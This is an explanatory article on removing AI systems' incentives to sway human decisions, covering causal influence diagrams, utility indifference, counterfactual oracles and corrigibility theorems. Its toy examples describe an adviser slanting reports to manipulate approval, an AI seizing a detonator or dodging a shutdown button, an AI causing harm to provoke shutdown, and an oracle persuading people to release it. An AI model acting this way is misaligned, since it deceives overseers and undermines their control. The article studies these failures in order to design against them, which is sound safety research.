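# Removing an AI's incentive to influence human choices: indifference, counterfactual oracles and path-specific objectives

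## Why would an AI try to influence a human decision, and what does it mean to remove the incentive?

AI systems that give advice, recommend content or answer questions are often scored on what a person does next, such as whether the person approves, clicks, buys or agrees. Such a system can raise its score by serving the person well or by changing what the person decides. AI safety researchers have proposed ways of rewriting the score so that changing the decision no longer raises it, while the person still makes the decision and the system keeps working. The off switch is a much-studied special case, because a system that loses score when people shut it down has a reason to stop them.

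Suppose an AI adviser reports on a proposed project to a manager, who then approves or refuses it. The adviser can send a plain report or a slanted one that plays down the risks. It gets a reward of 10 if the manager approves and 0 if the manager refuses, minus 1 if it slants the report, say because slanting takes extra work.

| Report | Chance of approval | Score if approved | Score if refused | Expected score |
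|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Slanted | 0.9 | 9 | −1 | 8 |

The plain report has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the slanted one 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so an adviser that maximises its expected score slants the report. No term in the score refers to deception. Slanting raises the expected score because it makes the manager more likely to approve. The extra 0.4 probability of approval adds 4 points, and the penalty subtracts 1.

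### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows where those 4 points come from. It is a graph of an agent's decisions, the variables they affect and the agent's score, with arrows for causal influence and no loops. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) follows the convention of drawing decisions as squares and scores as diamonds, with a dotted arrow into a decision from anything the agent can observe before it chooses. The adviser's diagram has three nodes, which are the report (a decision), the manager's answer (a chance variable) and the score. One arrow runs from the report to the answer, and another from the answer to the score. A third runs directly from the report to the score and represents the penalty for slanting.

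Saying that an AI is "trying" to do something needs some care, because many systems receive no score once their training is over. Everitt and colleagues call the score in such cases a useful kind of fiction, since the trained system still acts as if it were maximising the score it had in training. We can use the diagram to predict an AI's behaviour without claiming that the AI has an inner life.

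To calculate numbers from the diagram, we add a rule for each variable and put all the randomness into background factors. In the adviser example, suppose the manager is in one of ten equally likely frames of mind. In five she approves whichever report she reads, in four she approves only if she reads the slanted one, and in one she refuses either way. Other splits would fit the same probabilities, but this is the simplest. We can then ask what the manager would have done in the same frame of mind if she had read the other report.

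An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the rule for a variable X with the fixed value x and leaves every other rule unchanged. Under do(answer=approve), the plain report scores 10 and the slanted one 9. Under do(answer=refuse), they score 0 and −1. The plain report scores 1 more in both cases, so the adviser gains nothing from slanting the report when something it can't influence determines the answer.

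Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned this kind of reasoning into a definition. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over X, or an incentive to influence X for short, if for every optimal policy

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Here U is the total score, o is what the agent has observed, and X_d is the value X would have taken had the agent chosen d. On the left side, the agent follows its optimal policy, but X is set to X_d. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, makes explicit that the incentive exists if the two sides differ for at least one alternative d. The adviser's optimal policy is to slant the report, so the right side is 8. On the left side, the adviser still slants the report and loses 1 point for it, but the manager answers as she would have after the plain report,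 which gives 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. The two sides differ, so the adviser has the incentive.

Under this definition, an AI has an incentive to influence something only if doing so would be useful to it and it is able to do so. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but Carey and colleagues point out that the program usually has no way to make that happen. Counting the resignation as an incentive would therefore overstate what shapes the program's play.

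Often nobody knows the numbers, so we have to look for incentives using only the shape of the graph. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision admits an incentive over X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to the score. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever the agent does. If no path leads from X to the score, then changing X doesn't affect the score. In both cases the two sides of the formula agree. Conversely, for any graph with such a path through X, they show how to choose rules and probabilities that make the two sides differ.

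A diagram with a path admits an incentive, meaning that the incentive exists for some choice of numbers but not necessarily all. If there is no path, no choice of numbers creates the incentive. If the manager approved with probability 0.5 after either report, the adviser's diagram would still have the path, but the adviser would have no incentive. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it relies on the arrows being drawn correctly.

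Their example is a system that picks posts to maximise clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the path exists. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up strong feeling raise the click rate even if the user came for something else.

Removing the incentive therefore means changing the set-up until the two sides of the formula are equal. Cutting the arrow from the report to the manager would do this, but then the manager could not use the advice. The more interesting designs change what counts towards the score.

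Under this definition, an adviser has an incentive to influence the manager only if there is a difference under *every* optimal policy, so an adviser with no such incentive may still influence her. Suppose that slanting carried no penalty and always secured approval, but that the adviser could earn the same 10 by finding outside funds, in which case the manager's answer would not affect the score. The two sides match under the fundraising policy, so the adviser has no incentive to influence her, even though slanting would score just as well. "No incentive" here means only that the adviser can leave the manager alone without lowering its score.

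### Incentive, side effect and manipulation

Much of the argument about these designs depends on distinguishing three things that are easy to confuse: having an incentive to influence a decision, influencing it as a side effect, and manipulating the person who makes it.

Suppose the adviser now scores 10 for a one-page report, and nothing for a longer report or for approval. One page leaves no room for the section on risks, so the manager approves with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The effect on her is exactly as large as before, but the adviser no longer has an incentive to influence her, because no arrow leads from her answer to the score. The influence is a side effect of keeping the report short. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition excludes such effects, even when all optimal policies push a variable the same way. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives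 for Safer Agent Incentives*, attach the same caveat to their method, whose agents "may still systematically affect" what the method protects.

In ordinary language, the difference is intention. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a test for it. Suppose a variable were guaranteed to take the values that the agent's chosen act would have given it. The agent chose that act in order to affect the variable if some other act would then be at least as good, and no smaller set of guarantees would have been enough to make it so. If the first adviser is guaranteed its 0.9 chance of approval, the plain report scores 9 and the slanted one 8, so the adviser slanted its report in order to affect the manager's answer. If the brief adviser is given the same guarantee, one page still earns 10 and a longer report earns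 nothing, so the approvals were no part of its reason for being brief.

Halpern also distinguishes intending to affect a variable from intending the value it takes. A surgeon who operates on a lung cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies during the operation, the surgeon did not intend the death. Similarly, if an adviser slants a report and is still refused, as happens one time in ten, the adviser intended to affect the answer but did not intend the refusal.

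Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a flaw in this definition: it lets an agent intend outcomes that it does not believe it can influence. Their replacement ties intention to the circumstances in which the act made a difference. Under this definition, the adviser intended its slant to bring about approval in the four frames of mind where it changed the manager's answer, but not in the five where she would have approved anyway. The definition also handles the standard side-effect cases. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if the money were certain to come anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to burn anyway, so he intended the payout and not the loss of the car.

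Ward and colleagues proved that intention has the same graphical test as the incentive, a directed path from the decision through the variable to the score. With particular numbers, though, an agent can have the incentive without the intention. If slanting the report subtracts 5 from the adviser's score instead of 1, the slanted report scores 9 − 5 = 4 and the plain one scores 5. The adviser then sends the plain report to avoid the deduction, not to affect the manager. But it still has the incentive, because its expected score would be 9 instead of 5 if she answered as she would after a slanted report while it kept sending plain ones.

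Whether influence counts as manipulation depends on how it is exerted. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, draws the usual distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation forgoes that process by deceiving them. A causal influence diagram does not show this distinction. Suppose that instead of slanting the report, the adviser spends 1 on an extra test of the project and honestly reports the good result, which raises the chance of approval to 0.9. Every arrow and number in the diagram stays the same, and so does the incentive, but the manager now knows more than she did.

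Ward and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a recommender earns a point whenever the user watches. It can match the user's taste or show addictive material, and both policies earn the maximum. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) make the point about shutdown in *Corrigibility*. An agent may use extra resources to make sure that a new subsystem obeys its programmers, and the programmers may become less inclined to press the shutdown button when they see this. The agent has used resources in a way that shifts a human decision, but the act is not manipulative. They add that many manipulative acts do not have this form.

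An AI with an incentive to influence someone has not necessarily manipulated them, but we should expect it to wherever manipulation is the easiest way to get the answer it is rewarded for. Removing the incentive has a real drawback, because it also removes a motive for honest persuasion.

### Why not simply penalise manipulation?

The obvious alternative is to leave the score unchanged and add a penalty of 4 for every slanted report, which brings the total deduction for slanting to 5. As the sums above show, the adviser then sends the plain report, but it still has the same incentive to influence the manager's answer.

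Suppose the adviser has a third option, also invented, which is a report that describes every risk in full in an appendix and reaches the manager ten minutes before her deadline. This report doesn't fit the rule's description of a slanted report. Arranging it lowers the score by 1, and the manager approves with probability 0.8, so the expected score is 7 and the adviser sends it. The designers can add late appendices to the list of offences, but the highest-scoring report will then be another one they haven't thought of.

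Soares and colleagues make this objection in general terms in their paper on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept and assist correction by its overseers without manipulating them. They imagine an agent that maximises one goal but believes its programmers meant to give it another. The programmers may try to change the goal, which would be a loss as judged by the current one, so the agent benefits if they believe nothing is wrong. A penalty for deception leaves this incentive in place and gives the agent a reason to look for "exotic ways" of affecting their beliefs that the penalty doesn't define as deception.

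They go further and say that a system that runs such a search is badly designed even if everyone expects the search to fail. They compare it to a toaster that burns the bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

How much weight this deserves depends on whether the designers can list every offence, which they can in a small world. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or push a person off a short path into a river for a reward of 10. They grant that a penalty of 11 for pushing would solve the problem, since the short path would then yield −1.

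Farquhar and colleagues call parts of the world such as a person's beliefs and preferences delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for them and that deliberate action can easily harm them. There may be no acceptable ranking of a user's political views to build a reward on, and encoding one may be unethical. This also makes it hard to solve the problem by writing a better reward. Removing the incentive avoids this difficulty because the designer no longer has to say which beliefs the person should end up with, but the result is safe only if actions not aimed at those beliefs are unlikely to harm them.

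The case against penalties is an argument about capable optimisers, not an experimental finding. A weak system might never find the late appendix. The argument is also compatible with using a penalty as a second line of defence behind a design that has already removed the incentive. It seems strongest when the AI knows more ways of influencing people than its designers can name, and when people are poor at noticing that it is using them.

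Current AI systems can already influence people's choices to some extent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI models shifted people's views on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and had more than three times the effect of professional canvassers on real donations to charity. People were also bad at catching falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The models had instructions to persuade, so the experiments measure ability and not incentive. Most of the effect on attitudes had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but an AI could influence many decisions, such as an approval or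 a shutdown, with an effect that lasted only an afternoon.

Three kinds of design are meant to remove the incentive. Utility indifference adds a compensating term to the AI's score, so that the AI expects the same score whichever way the human decides. A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering AI that is rewarded only for answers that no person reads. A path-specific objective scores an action only on its effects along chosen causal paths, leaving out others such as those that run through the person.

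## How does utility indifference cancel the gain from swaying a decision?

Utility indifference gives the adviser extra points to make up for the 10 it loses when the manager refuses. The main difficulty is giving the right number of points at the right time.

### The detonator

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with a story in which people have built a powerful AI whose goals they don't fully understand. Someone holds a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign that it is turning against humanity. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before doing anything suspicious. If it valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, it might still defect, but it would probably leave the detonator alone, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail.

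The designers could try to give the explosion the same value as defection directly. But if they knew how much the AI valued defection, they could just lower that value. Armstrong wanted a method for cases where nobody understands the AI's goals that well. He takes a random event with two outcomes, such as a quantum measurement, and wires the explosives so that one of the outcomes sets them off. He then sorts all possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to the event. Within a group, let A be the expected score if the explosives go off and B the expected score if they don't. Worlds without an explosion keep their old score, and every world with an explosion gets

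new score = old score − A + B.

The expected score after an explosion is now A − A + B = B, the same as without one. Armstrong proved that an AI maximising the new score makes the same decisions before the event however likely an explosion is.

The same trick works for an off button. Indifference changes the AI's values and leaves its beliefs accurate. An earlier suggestion was to make the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, objected that "nobody will press the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and that it is risky to give a false belief to an AI that may become superintelligent. In his version, pressing the button sends a shutdown signal along a wire, and a random event on the wire almost always lets the signal through but very occasionally blocks it. The designers only have to define that event.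 A blocked signal leaves the AI running, so if they give a successful shutdown the same expected score as a blocked one, the AI loses nothing when someone presses the button.

The event has to be truly unpredictable. If the AI worked out in advance that the signal was certain to get through, the formula would require the expected score in worlds the AI knew to be impossible, which means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement because it is unpredictable and its probability stays fixed.

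*Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, describes the 2010 report as the first technical proposal for any part of the corrigibility problem. According to the article, Armstrong posed the problem of indifference clearly but did not solve it.

### A shutdown button in three steps

Soares and colleagues applied the adjustment to the press of the shutdown button itself, which the AI may be able to influence. In their model, the AI takes a first action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the AI sees their choice and takes a second action. The model uses two scores. The normal score, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, which they don't fully trust. The shutdown score, U_S, is higher if the AI shuts down.

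The problem is to combine these into one score, U, that meets five conditions. The AI should shut down if the shutdown button is pressed. It should have no reason to prevent a press or to cause one. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should maximise U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, with a fixed payoff for shutting down. The first two theorems of Soares and colleagues show what goes wrong if that payoff is too low or too high. In the adviser example, a refusal plays the part of the press. Suppose a refusal pays r instead of 0, and slanting the report still costs 1 whatever the manager answers. The expected scores are

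plain report: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × r = 5 + 0.5r

slanted report: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (r − 1) = 8 + 0.1r.

The slanted report scores higher whenever r is below 7.5. The first theorem generalises this to any action that lowers the normal score but makes a press less likely. If the shutdown payoff is low enough, the AI prefers that action to an honest default.

The second theorem covers the opposite case. Suppose the adviser could also send an alarmist report, which lowers its score by 1 and cuts the chance of approval to 0.1. Its expected score would be 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (r − 1) = 0.9r, which is higher than the plain report's whenever r is above 12.5. The adviser would then frighten the manager into refusing. Soares and colleagues point out that this could be very dangerous with a real shutdown button. If the AI can't reach the button itself, it might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press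 it.

The plain report therefore wins only if r lies between 7.5 and 12.5, and this range shrinks as manipulation takes less effort. If the effort of slanting or alarmism lowers the adviser's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, r has to lie between 9.75 and 10.25. If it doesn't lower the payoff at all, even the smallest departure from 10 gives the adviser a reason to manipulate. We should expect manipulation to take little effort for a capable AI, so a rough guess at the right payoff won't be enough.

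### The compensating payment

A fixed payoff of 10 also stops working once the AI's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more by staying on, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown. An AI that suffers a heavy loss has a reason to cause a shutdown, which would spare it a bad score.

Their solution is to let the payment depend on the first action, a. If nobody presses the button, U is U_N. If somebody does, U is U_S + f(a), where

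f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The first term gives the AI the score it would have expected without a press, so it gains nothing by preventing one. The second term subtracts the score it expects for shutting down, so it gains nothing by causing a press either.

To see the effect on the first action, let p be the probability of a press after a. Then

E[U; a] = (1 − p) × E[U_N | no press; a] + p × (E[U_S | press; a] + f(a)).

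Substituting for f(a) turns the last bracket into E[U_N | no press; a]. The two terms now contain the same expectation, weighted by 1 − p and p, so

E[U; a] = E[U_N | no press; a].

The probability of a press no longer affects the AI's first action, which the AI chooses to maximise the normal score as if nobody will press the button. Until it sees whether the button has been pressed, it behaves like an AI that maximises U_N and is sure that no press will come, even though its beliefs about the press may be accurate.

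The adviser's scores with compensation are as follows.

| Report | Score if approved | Score if refused | Payment after a refusal | Refused, with payment | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slanted | 9 | −1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The plain report scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the slanted one scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9. Slanting still makes approval more likely, but approval no longer scores higher than refusal. Slanting's only effect on the score is a 1-point loss, so the adviser sends the plain report.

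The formal test also finds that the compensated adviser has no incentive to influence the manager's answer. Suppose it sends the plain report but the manager answers as she would have after the slanted one. The expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10, the same as before. The causal influence diagram still has a path from the report through her answer to the score, but the payment cancels the effect along that path.

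The incentive disappears only through this cancellation, so the payment has to be accurate according to the AI's own beliefs. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) stresses that designers should calculate it from the AI's model of the world, even where that model is wrong. Suppose the adviser wrongly believes that an approved project will earn it 20. If the designers pay 10 after a refusal because they know the true figure is 10, the adviser expects 15 from the plain report and 18 from the slanted one, so it slants the report. If they base the payment on the adviser's mistaken estimate, it expects 20 from the plain report and 19 from the slanted one, so it reports plainly.

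After a press, nothing the AI does can change the payment, because it depends only on the first action. Suppose the refused adviser can stop work, which scores 0, or carry on regardless, which scores −5. A payment of 10 raises these scores to 10 and 5, so the adviser still stops. Soares and colleagues prove in their third theorem that this holds in general, so after a press the AI acts as if U_S were its only score.

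Because f adds the same amount to every second action, it doesn't affect which one the AI chooses after a press. We can therefore work out that choice from U_S alone and then use it to calculate f. This means the definition isn't circular, even though f depends on the AI's choice, which seems to depend on U, which contains f.

The payment does not meet all five conditions. It does not remove side effects on the manager, the AI can gain by making button presses coincide with bad luck, and the AI has no reason to make successor agents obey the button.

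In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) restate the method as an algorithm. Their model has separate variables for the person's request (H = 0 for a shutdown request, H = 1 for no request), the AI's decision to obey and the shutdown itself, so it can represent an AI that tries to obey but can't stop other systems it has set running. The algorithm finds the best second-stage behaviour for each first-stage policy, uses it to calculate f, and then picks the policies with the highest expected total.

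The last line of the algorithm contains what looks like a misprint in the preprint. After a shutdown request it awards the normal reward plus f, where the derivation needs the shutdown reward plus f. The corrected line maximises

E[H × R_N + (1 − H) × (R_S + f)],

where R_N and R_S are the normal and shutdown rewards. The difference matters, because f can't influence the second action. An AI that followed the printed line would go on maximising its normal reward after the request and would have no reason to shut down. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that weighs both rewards at the second stage, according to how likely it thinks it is that the request came, and only the corrected line produces that agent.

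### Events that the AI can rig

Compensation cancels what the AI would gain by influencing an event that its score depends on. Another approach is to make the score depend on an event the AI can't influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the AI can change its probability by choosing a different policy. An event is unriggable if its probability, at every point in the AI's history, is the same under every policy.

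They illustrate this with a robot at the entrance to a concert. Half the people arriving are adults and half are under 18, and each looks like a member of their true age group with probability 2/3. The robot can give someone an "18 and over" wristband, withhold it, or ask for ID at a loss of 1 point. One time in a hundred, a human then checks the person's ID and, if the robot's decision was wrong, corrects it and deducts 1 point from the robot. Later the same robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

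If the entrance job were all that counted, the robot would give wristbands only to people who look adult. Someone who looks under age is under age with probability 2/3, so giving them a wristband leads to a fine with probability 2/300, while withholding it leads to a fine with probability 1/300.

The bar job reverses the robot's choice. If the robot gives this person a wristband, with probability 298/300 they keep it and the robot later earns 1 point by serving them. With probability 2/300 a human removes it, and the robot is fined and sells nothing. The expected score is (298 − 2)/300, or about 0.99. If the robot withholds the wristband, it scores 0. Almost always nothing happens, and with probability 1/300 the person turns out to be an adult, so the robot loses 1 point for its mistake and earns 1 point at the bar. If it asks for ID, it loses 1 point and makes a sale a third of the time,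 for an expected score of −2/3.

So the robot gives everyone a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate that this earns it 0.99 per person on average, against about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look adult. A fine large enough to make the robot screen people properly at the entrance is far too small once wristbands also bring in money at the bar.

The first remedy, the policy counterfactual, scores the robot on what would have happened under a default policy chosen by the designers. Here the default is to ask everybody for ID, so every adult would have a wristband and no minor would. Whether a person would have had a wristband then depends only on whether they are an adult, which the robot can't change. Serving a person who looks under age now loses a third of a point on average, even if the robot has given that person a wristband, so it has no reason to hand one out.

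The default policy doesn't have to be good, because the designers use it only to calculate the score. A robot that followed it would score −1 on average. In the adviser example, the designers could use the plain report as the default and award 10 if the manager would have approved after reading it. Slanting the report can't change how the manager would have responded to the plain one, so the plain report scores 5 and the slanted one 4.

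If an AI's score depends on whether people would have pressed the button under some default policy, the AI has no reason to respond when they actually press it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that this method, the policy counterfactual, is not useful where people need an event such as a button press to give them real control over the AI.

The causal counterfactual restores this control. It uses two unriggable events, each of which guarantees one outcome whatever the AI does. When a human checks someone's ID, that person ends up with a wristband if they are an adult and without one if they are a minor. If a human checked, serving a drink now earns the AI 1 point for an adult and loses it 1 point for a minor. If no human checked, serving scores nothing.

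The robot can't influence whether a human checks or how old the person is, so it gains nothing at the bar by handing out extra wristbands. But the wristband still determines whom it serves. Unless it has received a fine, the robot doesn't know whether a human checked, and its choice only matters if one did. In that case a person with a wristband must be an adult and a person without one must be a minor, so the robot serves people with wristbands and refuses everyone else.

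The table gives the robot's expected total over 300 people who look underage. It also includes the compensating payment, which here takes back the robot's expected bar earnings when it moves from the entrance to the bar.

| Method | Gives a wristband | Withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 296 | 0 |
| Policy counterfactual | −2 | 0 |
| Causal counterfactual | −1 | 0 |
| Compensating payment | −2 | −1 |

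Withholding the wristband scores higher with any of the three corrections. The margins are tiny because the two choices now differ only in the small risk of a fine and a little information about the person's age.

These are calculations for a two-step world in which the robot knows every probability, not results from a trained system. The causal counterfactual also works only if the robot can never rule out that a human checked the person's ID. If the robot knew that no human had, every drink would score zero, and it couldn't use the score to decide whom to serve.

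### When to calculate the payment

The compensating reward depends on what the AI expects, and its expectations change as it acts. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that calculating the reward at the wrong moment can leave the AI with a reason to avoid the button. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI tries to learn what a person wants and act on it.

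In Carey's example, a safe plan is worth 1 to the person, and a risky plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One time in ten, the AI has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky plan at 2 or 54. The programmers hard-coded the AI to shut down on request, but the person can make the request only in a "button state" on the way to the risky plan. When the AI reaches that state, the programmers set the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the AI would expect from carrying on.

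This makes the AI indifferent once it is in the button state, but the AI can also take a detour around that state. If the detour gives the AI slightly less utility, a faulty AI goes through the button state and shuts down when told to. The person can then get 1 from a sound AI and 0 from a faulty one, for an expected value of 0.9. If the detour gives slightly more utility, perhaps because the AI can reuse the button's parts, the faulty AI takes it. In the 5% of cases where the AI is faulty and the plan is harmful, the person loses 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, no set of instructions gives a positive expected value.

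The formula from Soares and colleagues has the same weakness, because it calculates a separate compensating term for each first action. The AI maximises its normal score given that the button isn't pressed, and that score is slightly higher on the detour. It won't give up any of that score to avoid the button, but it will avoid the button if doing so raises the score at all.

We could instead calculate the reward for shutting down before the AI chooses its route, and set it equal to the most the AI could expect by avoiding shutdown. The detour then has no advantage. But the AI is exactly indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative, so its score doesn't determine which it will do. An adviser guaranteed a score of 10 for any refusal could send a plain report or ask the manager to refuse.

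Carey considers letting the person break such ties. But the AI would be indifferent wherever its actions could change the probability of a shutdown, so it would have to defer to the person in all of those situations, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy. He leaves the problem unresolved.

Armstrong calculates the payment at the moment of change, in a version where people replace the AI's old score u with a new score v. When the signal to change arrives, the AI's score becomes

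v − E[v | change] + E[u | no change],

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. He proves that the AI maximises u before the change and v after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

One odd consequence of the proof is that an indifferent AI can waste real opportunities whenever a change to its score is coming. Suppose the AI can earn 4 points of u today or 6 next week, but not both, and it knows that its score will change from u to v tomorrow. It waits, because the compensatory reward will credit it with the 6 points it would have earned if its score had stayed the same. By next week it is maximising v and has no reason to collect the 6 points of u, so it collects neither amount. Armstrong presents this as evidence that the AI doesn't plan strategically around the change, which is what he wanted.

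An AI that makes many decisions needs a new compensating utility term each time its prospects change, and Arbital describes a dilemma here. If the AI plans with today's term, it will disagree with its later self, which will use a different one. If it plans with the later terms in mind, it has no incentive to avoid damaging its ability to shut down well, because the term will rise to fully offset the damage.

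## How does an oracle scored only on unread answers avoid steering its readers?

A counterfactual oracle needs no compensating reward, because nothing its readers do can change its score. The tradeoff is that the AI can only answer questions, and it earns rewards only for the few answers that people never see.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

The answers to some questions about the future depend on the reply. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that is rewarded for predicting share prices accurately. It could predict that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If traders trust the system enough, they abandon the company, it goes bankrupt, and the system earns full reward for a self-fulfilling prophecy. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the traders, just as the adviser had with the manager.

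More than one forecast of the same event can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast puts the risk below 50%, and a 95% chance if the forecast is higher, because depositors then withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 95% are both correct once published. They have the same expected squared error, so scoring the forecaster on accuracy gives it no reason to prefer the forecast that makes failure less likely.

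In other cases no published forecast is correct. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient dies 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it. A forecast above 70% therefore lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or below leaves it at 90%. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, the closest the predictor can get to 90% without triggering the extra care. A predictor that maximises its accuracy will choose that forecast, and these patients won't get the extra care.

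Researchers call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. Hudson points out that the usual accuracy scores are higher on average when outcomes are more certain, so a capable predictor has an incentive to make the world more predictable. He warns that in the worst case this could be an incentive to kill people, because dead people are more predictable than living ones.

### The erasure event

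The distinction between public and private predictions is old. Private predictions can't influence the outcome because, for example, they stay in a desk drawer. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) cites two 1954 papers showing that for some problems there is a public prediction that matches the outcome it brings about. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) instead describes an oracle that earns its reward for private predictions, and people then use its answers in public.

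1. A person asks for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle outputs an answer, o.
2. With a small probability, a random erasure event hides the answer.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome, takes the value of F from a source chosen in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

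Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible messages would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would send that message. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from sending it, because its reward is fixed at zero if people read the message, and an unread message can't persuade anyone.

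The oracle still has a reason to answer well. Its reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)², which gives

E[R] = −P(E) × (Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)²).

Var(F | E) measures how much F varies when nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't change this variance or the expected value E[F | E], because an unread answer has no effect on F. Only the squared difference between o and E[F | E] depends on the oracle's answer, so the best answer is E[F | E], the expected outcome given an erasure. If profit after an erasure is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 loses 4 points on average, while an answer of 7 loses 5. Making erasures rarer shrinks the expected loss from every answer by the same factor,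 so it doesn't change which answer is best.

The oracle must not be able to influence whether its answer is erased. Under this scoring rule, it usually takes a loss when the answer is erased and scores zero when the answer is read, so it would gain by making erasures less likely if it could. In the terms used for the wristband robot, the erasure has to be unriggable.

The same method works for other kinds of question. The oracle can name the most likely of several outcomes and state a probability, o, for it. Suppose it scores 2o − o² if the named outcome happens and −o² if it doesn't. If the outcome has probability p, the oracle maximizes its expected score by reporting o = p, which gives p². Naming an outcome with probability 0.5 gives an expected score of 0.25, and naming one with probability 0.3 gives 0.09, so the oracle names the more likely one. People can also ask many questions at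 once and add up the scores when an erasure occurs.

### The company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the first company earned 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70% of the profit it would have made if the prediction had gone unread, plus 60% of the predicted figure.

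One company earns 6 when nobody reads the prediction. If the oracle predicts 6 and people read the prediction, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An ordinary predictor that learned from the results of published predictions would then raise its estimate. A prediction of 7.8 would produce a profit of 8.88, and repeated corrections would move the prediction toward 10.5, where it would match the profit because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The experiment did not include an ordinary predictor, but this result follows from the profit rule.

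The oracle learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on read ones. Under the profit rule, when people read a correct prediction of the unread profit, the actual profit rises by 30%, so the oracle should be off by 1.8 for this company. If people ask about all 26 companies equally often, the mean squared error on read predictions should be about 19.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to answer the intended question, which is about a world in which nobody reads its answer. It doesn't test whether the design stops manipulation, because this network could only output a number and couldn't plan to influence investors.

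### Modelling the unread world

Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a causal influence diagram with two copies of the world. In the actual copy, people read the answer and it affects what happens. In the counterfactual copy, nobody reads it. The oracle's score depends only on its answer and the state of the counterfactual copy. Because no path leads from the answer through its actual readers to the score, the oracle has no incentive to influence them, whatever probabilities and scoring function the diagram is given. Utility indifference, by contrast, leaves a path from the answer through its readers to the score.

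Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, removes the need to hide any real answers. His oracle learns a model of the world from experience, then makes a copy altered so that people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in the copy and displays that answer in the real world.

The oracle has to predict how people respond to a blank screen, but its records contain no examples of this. Actually erasing some answers would supply this data, and Holtman regards such erasures as a kind of exploration. He also suggests using the times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer gave them no more information about the current question than a blank screen would have.

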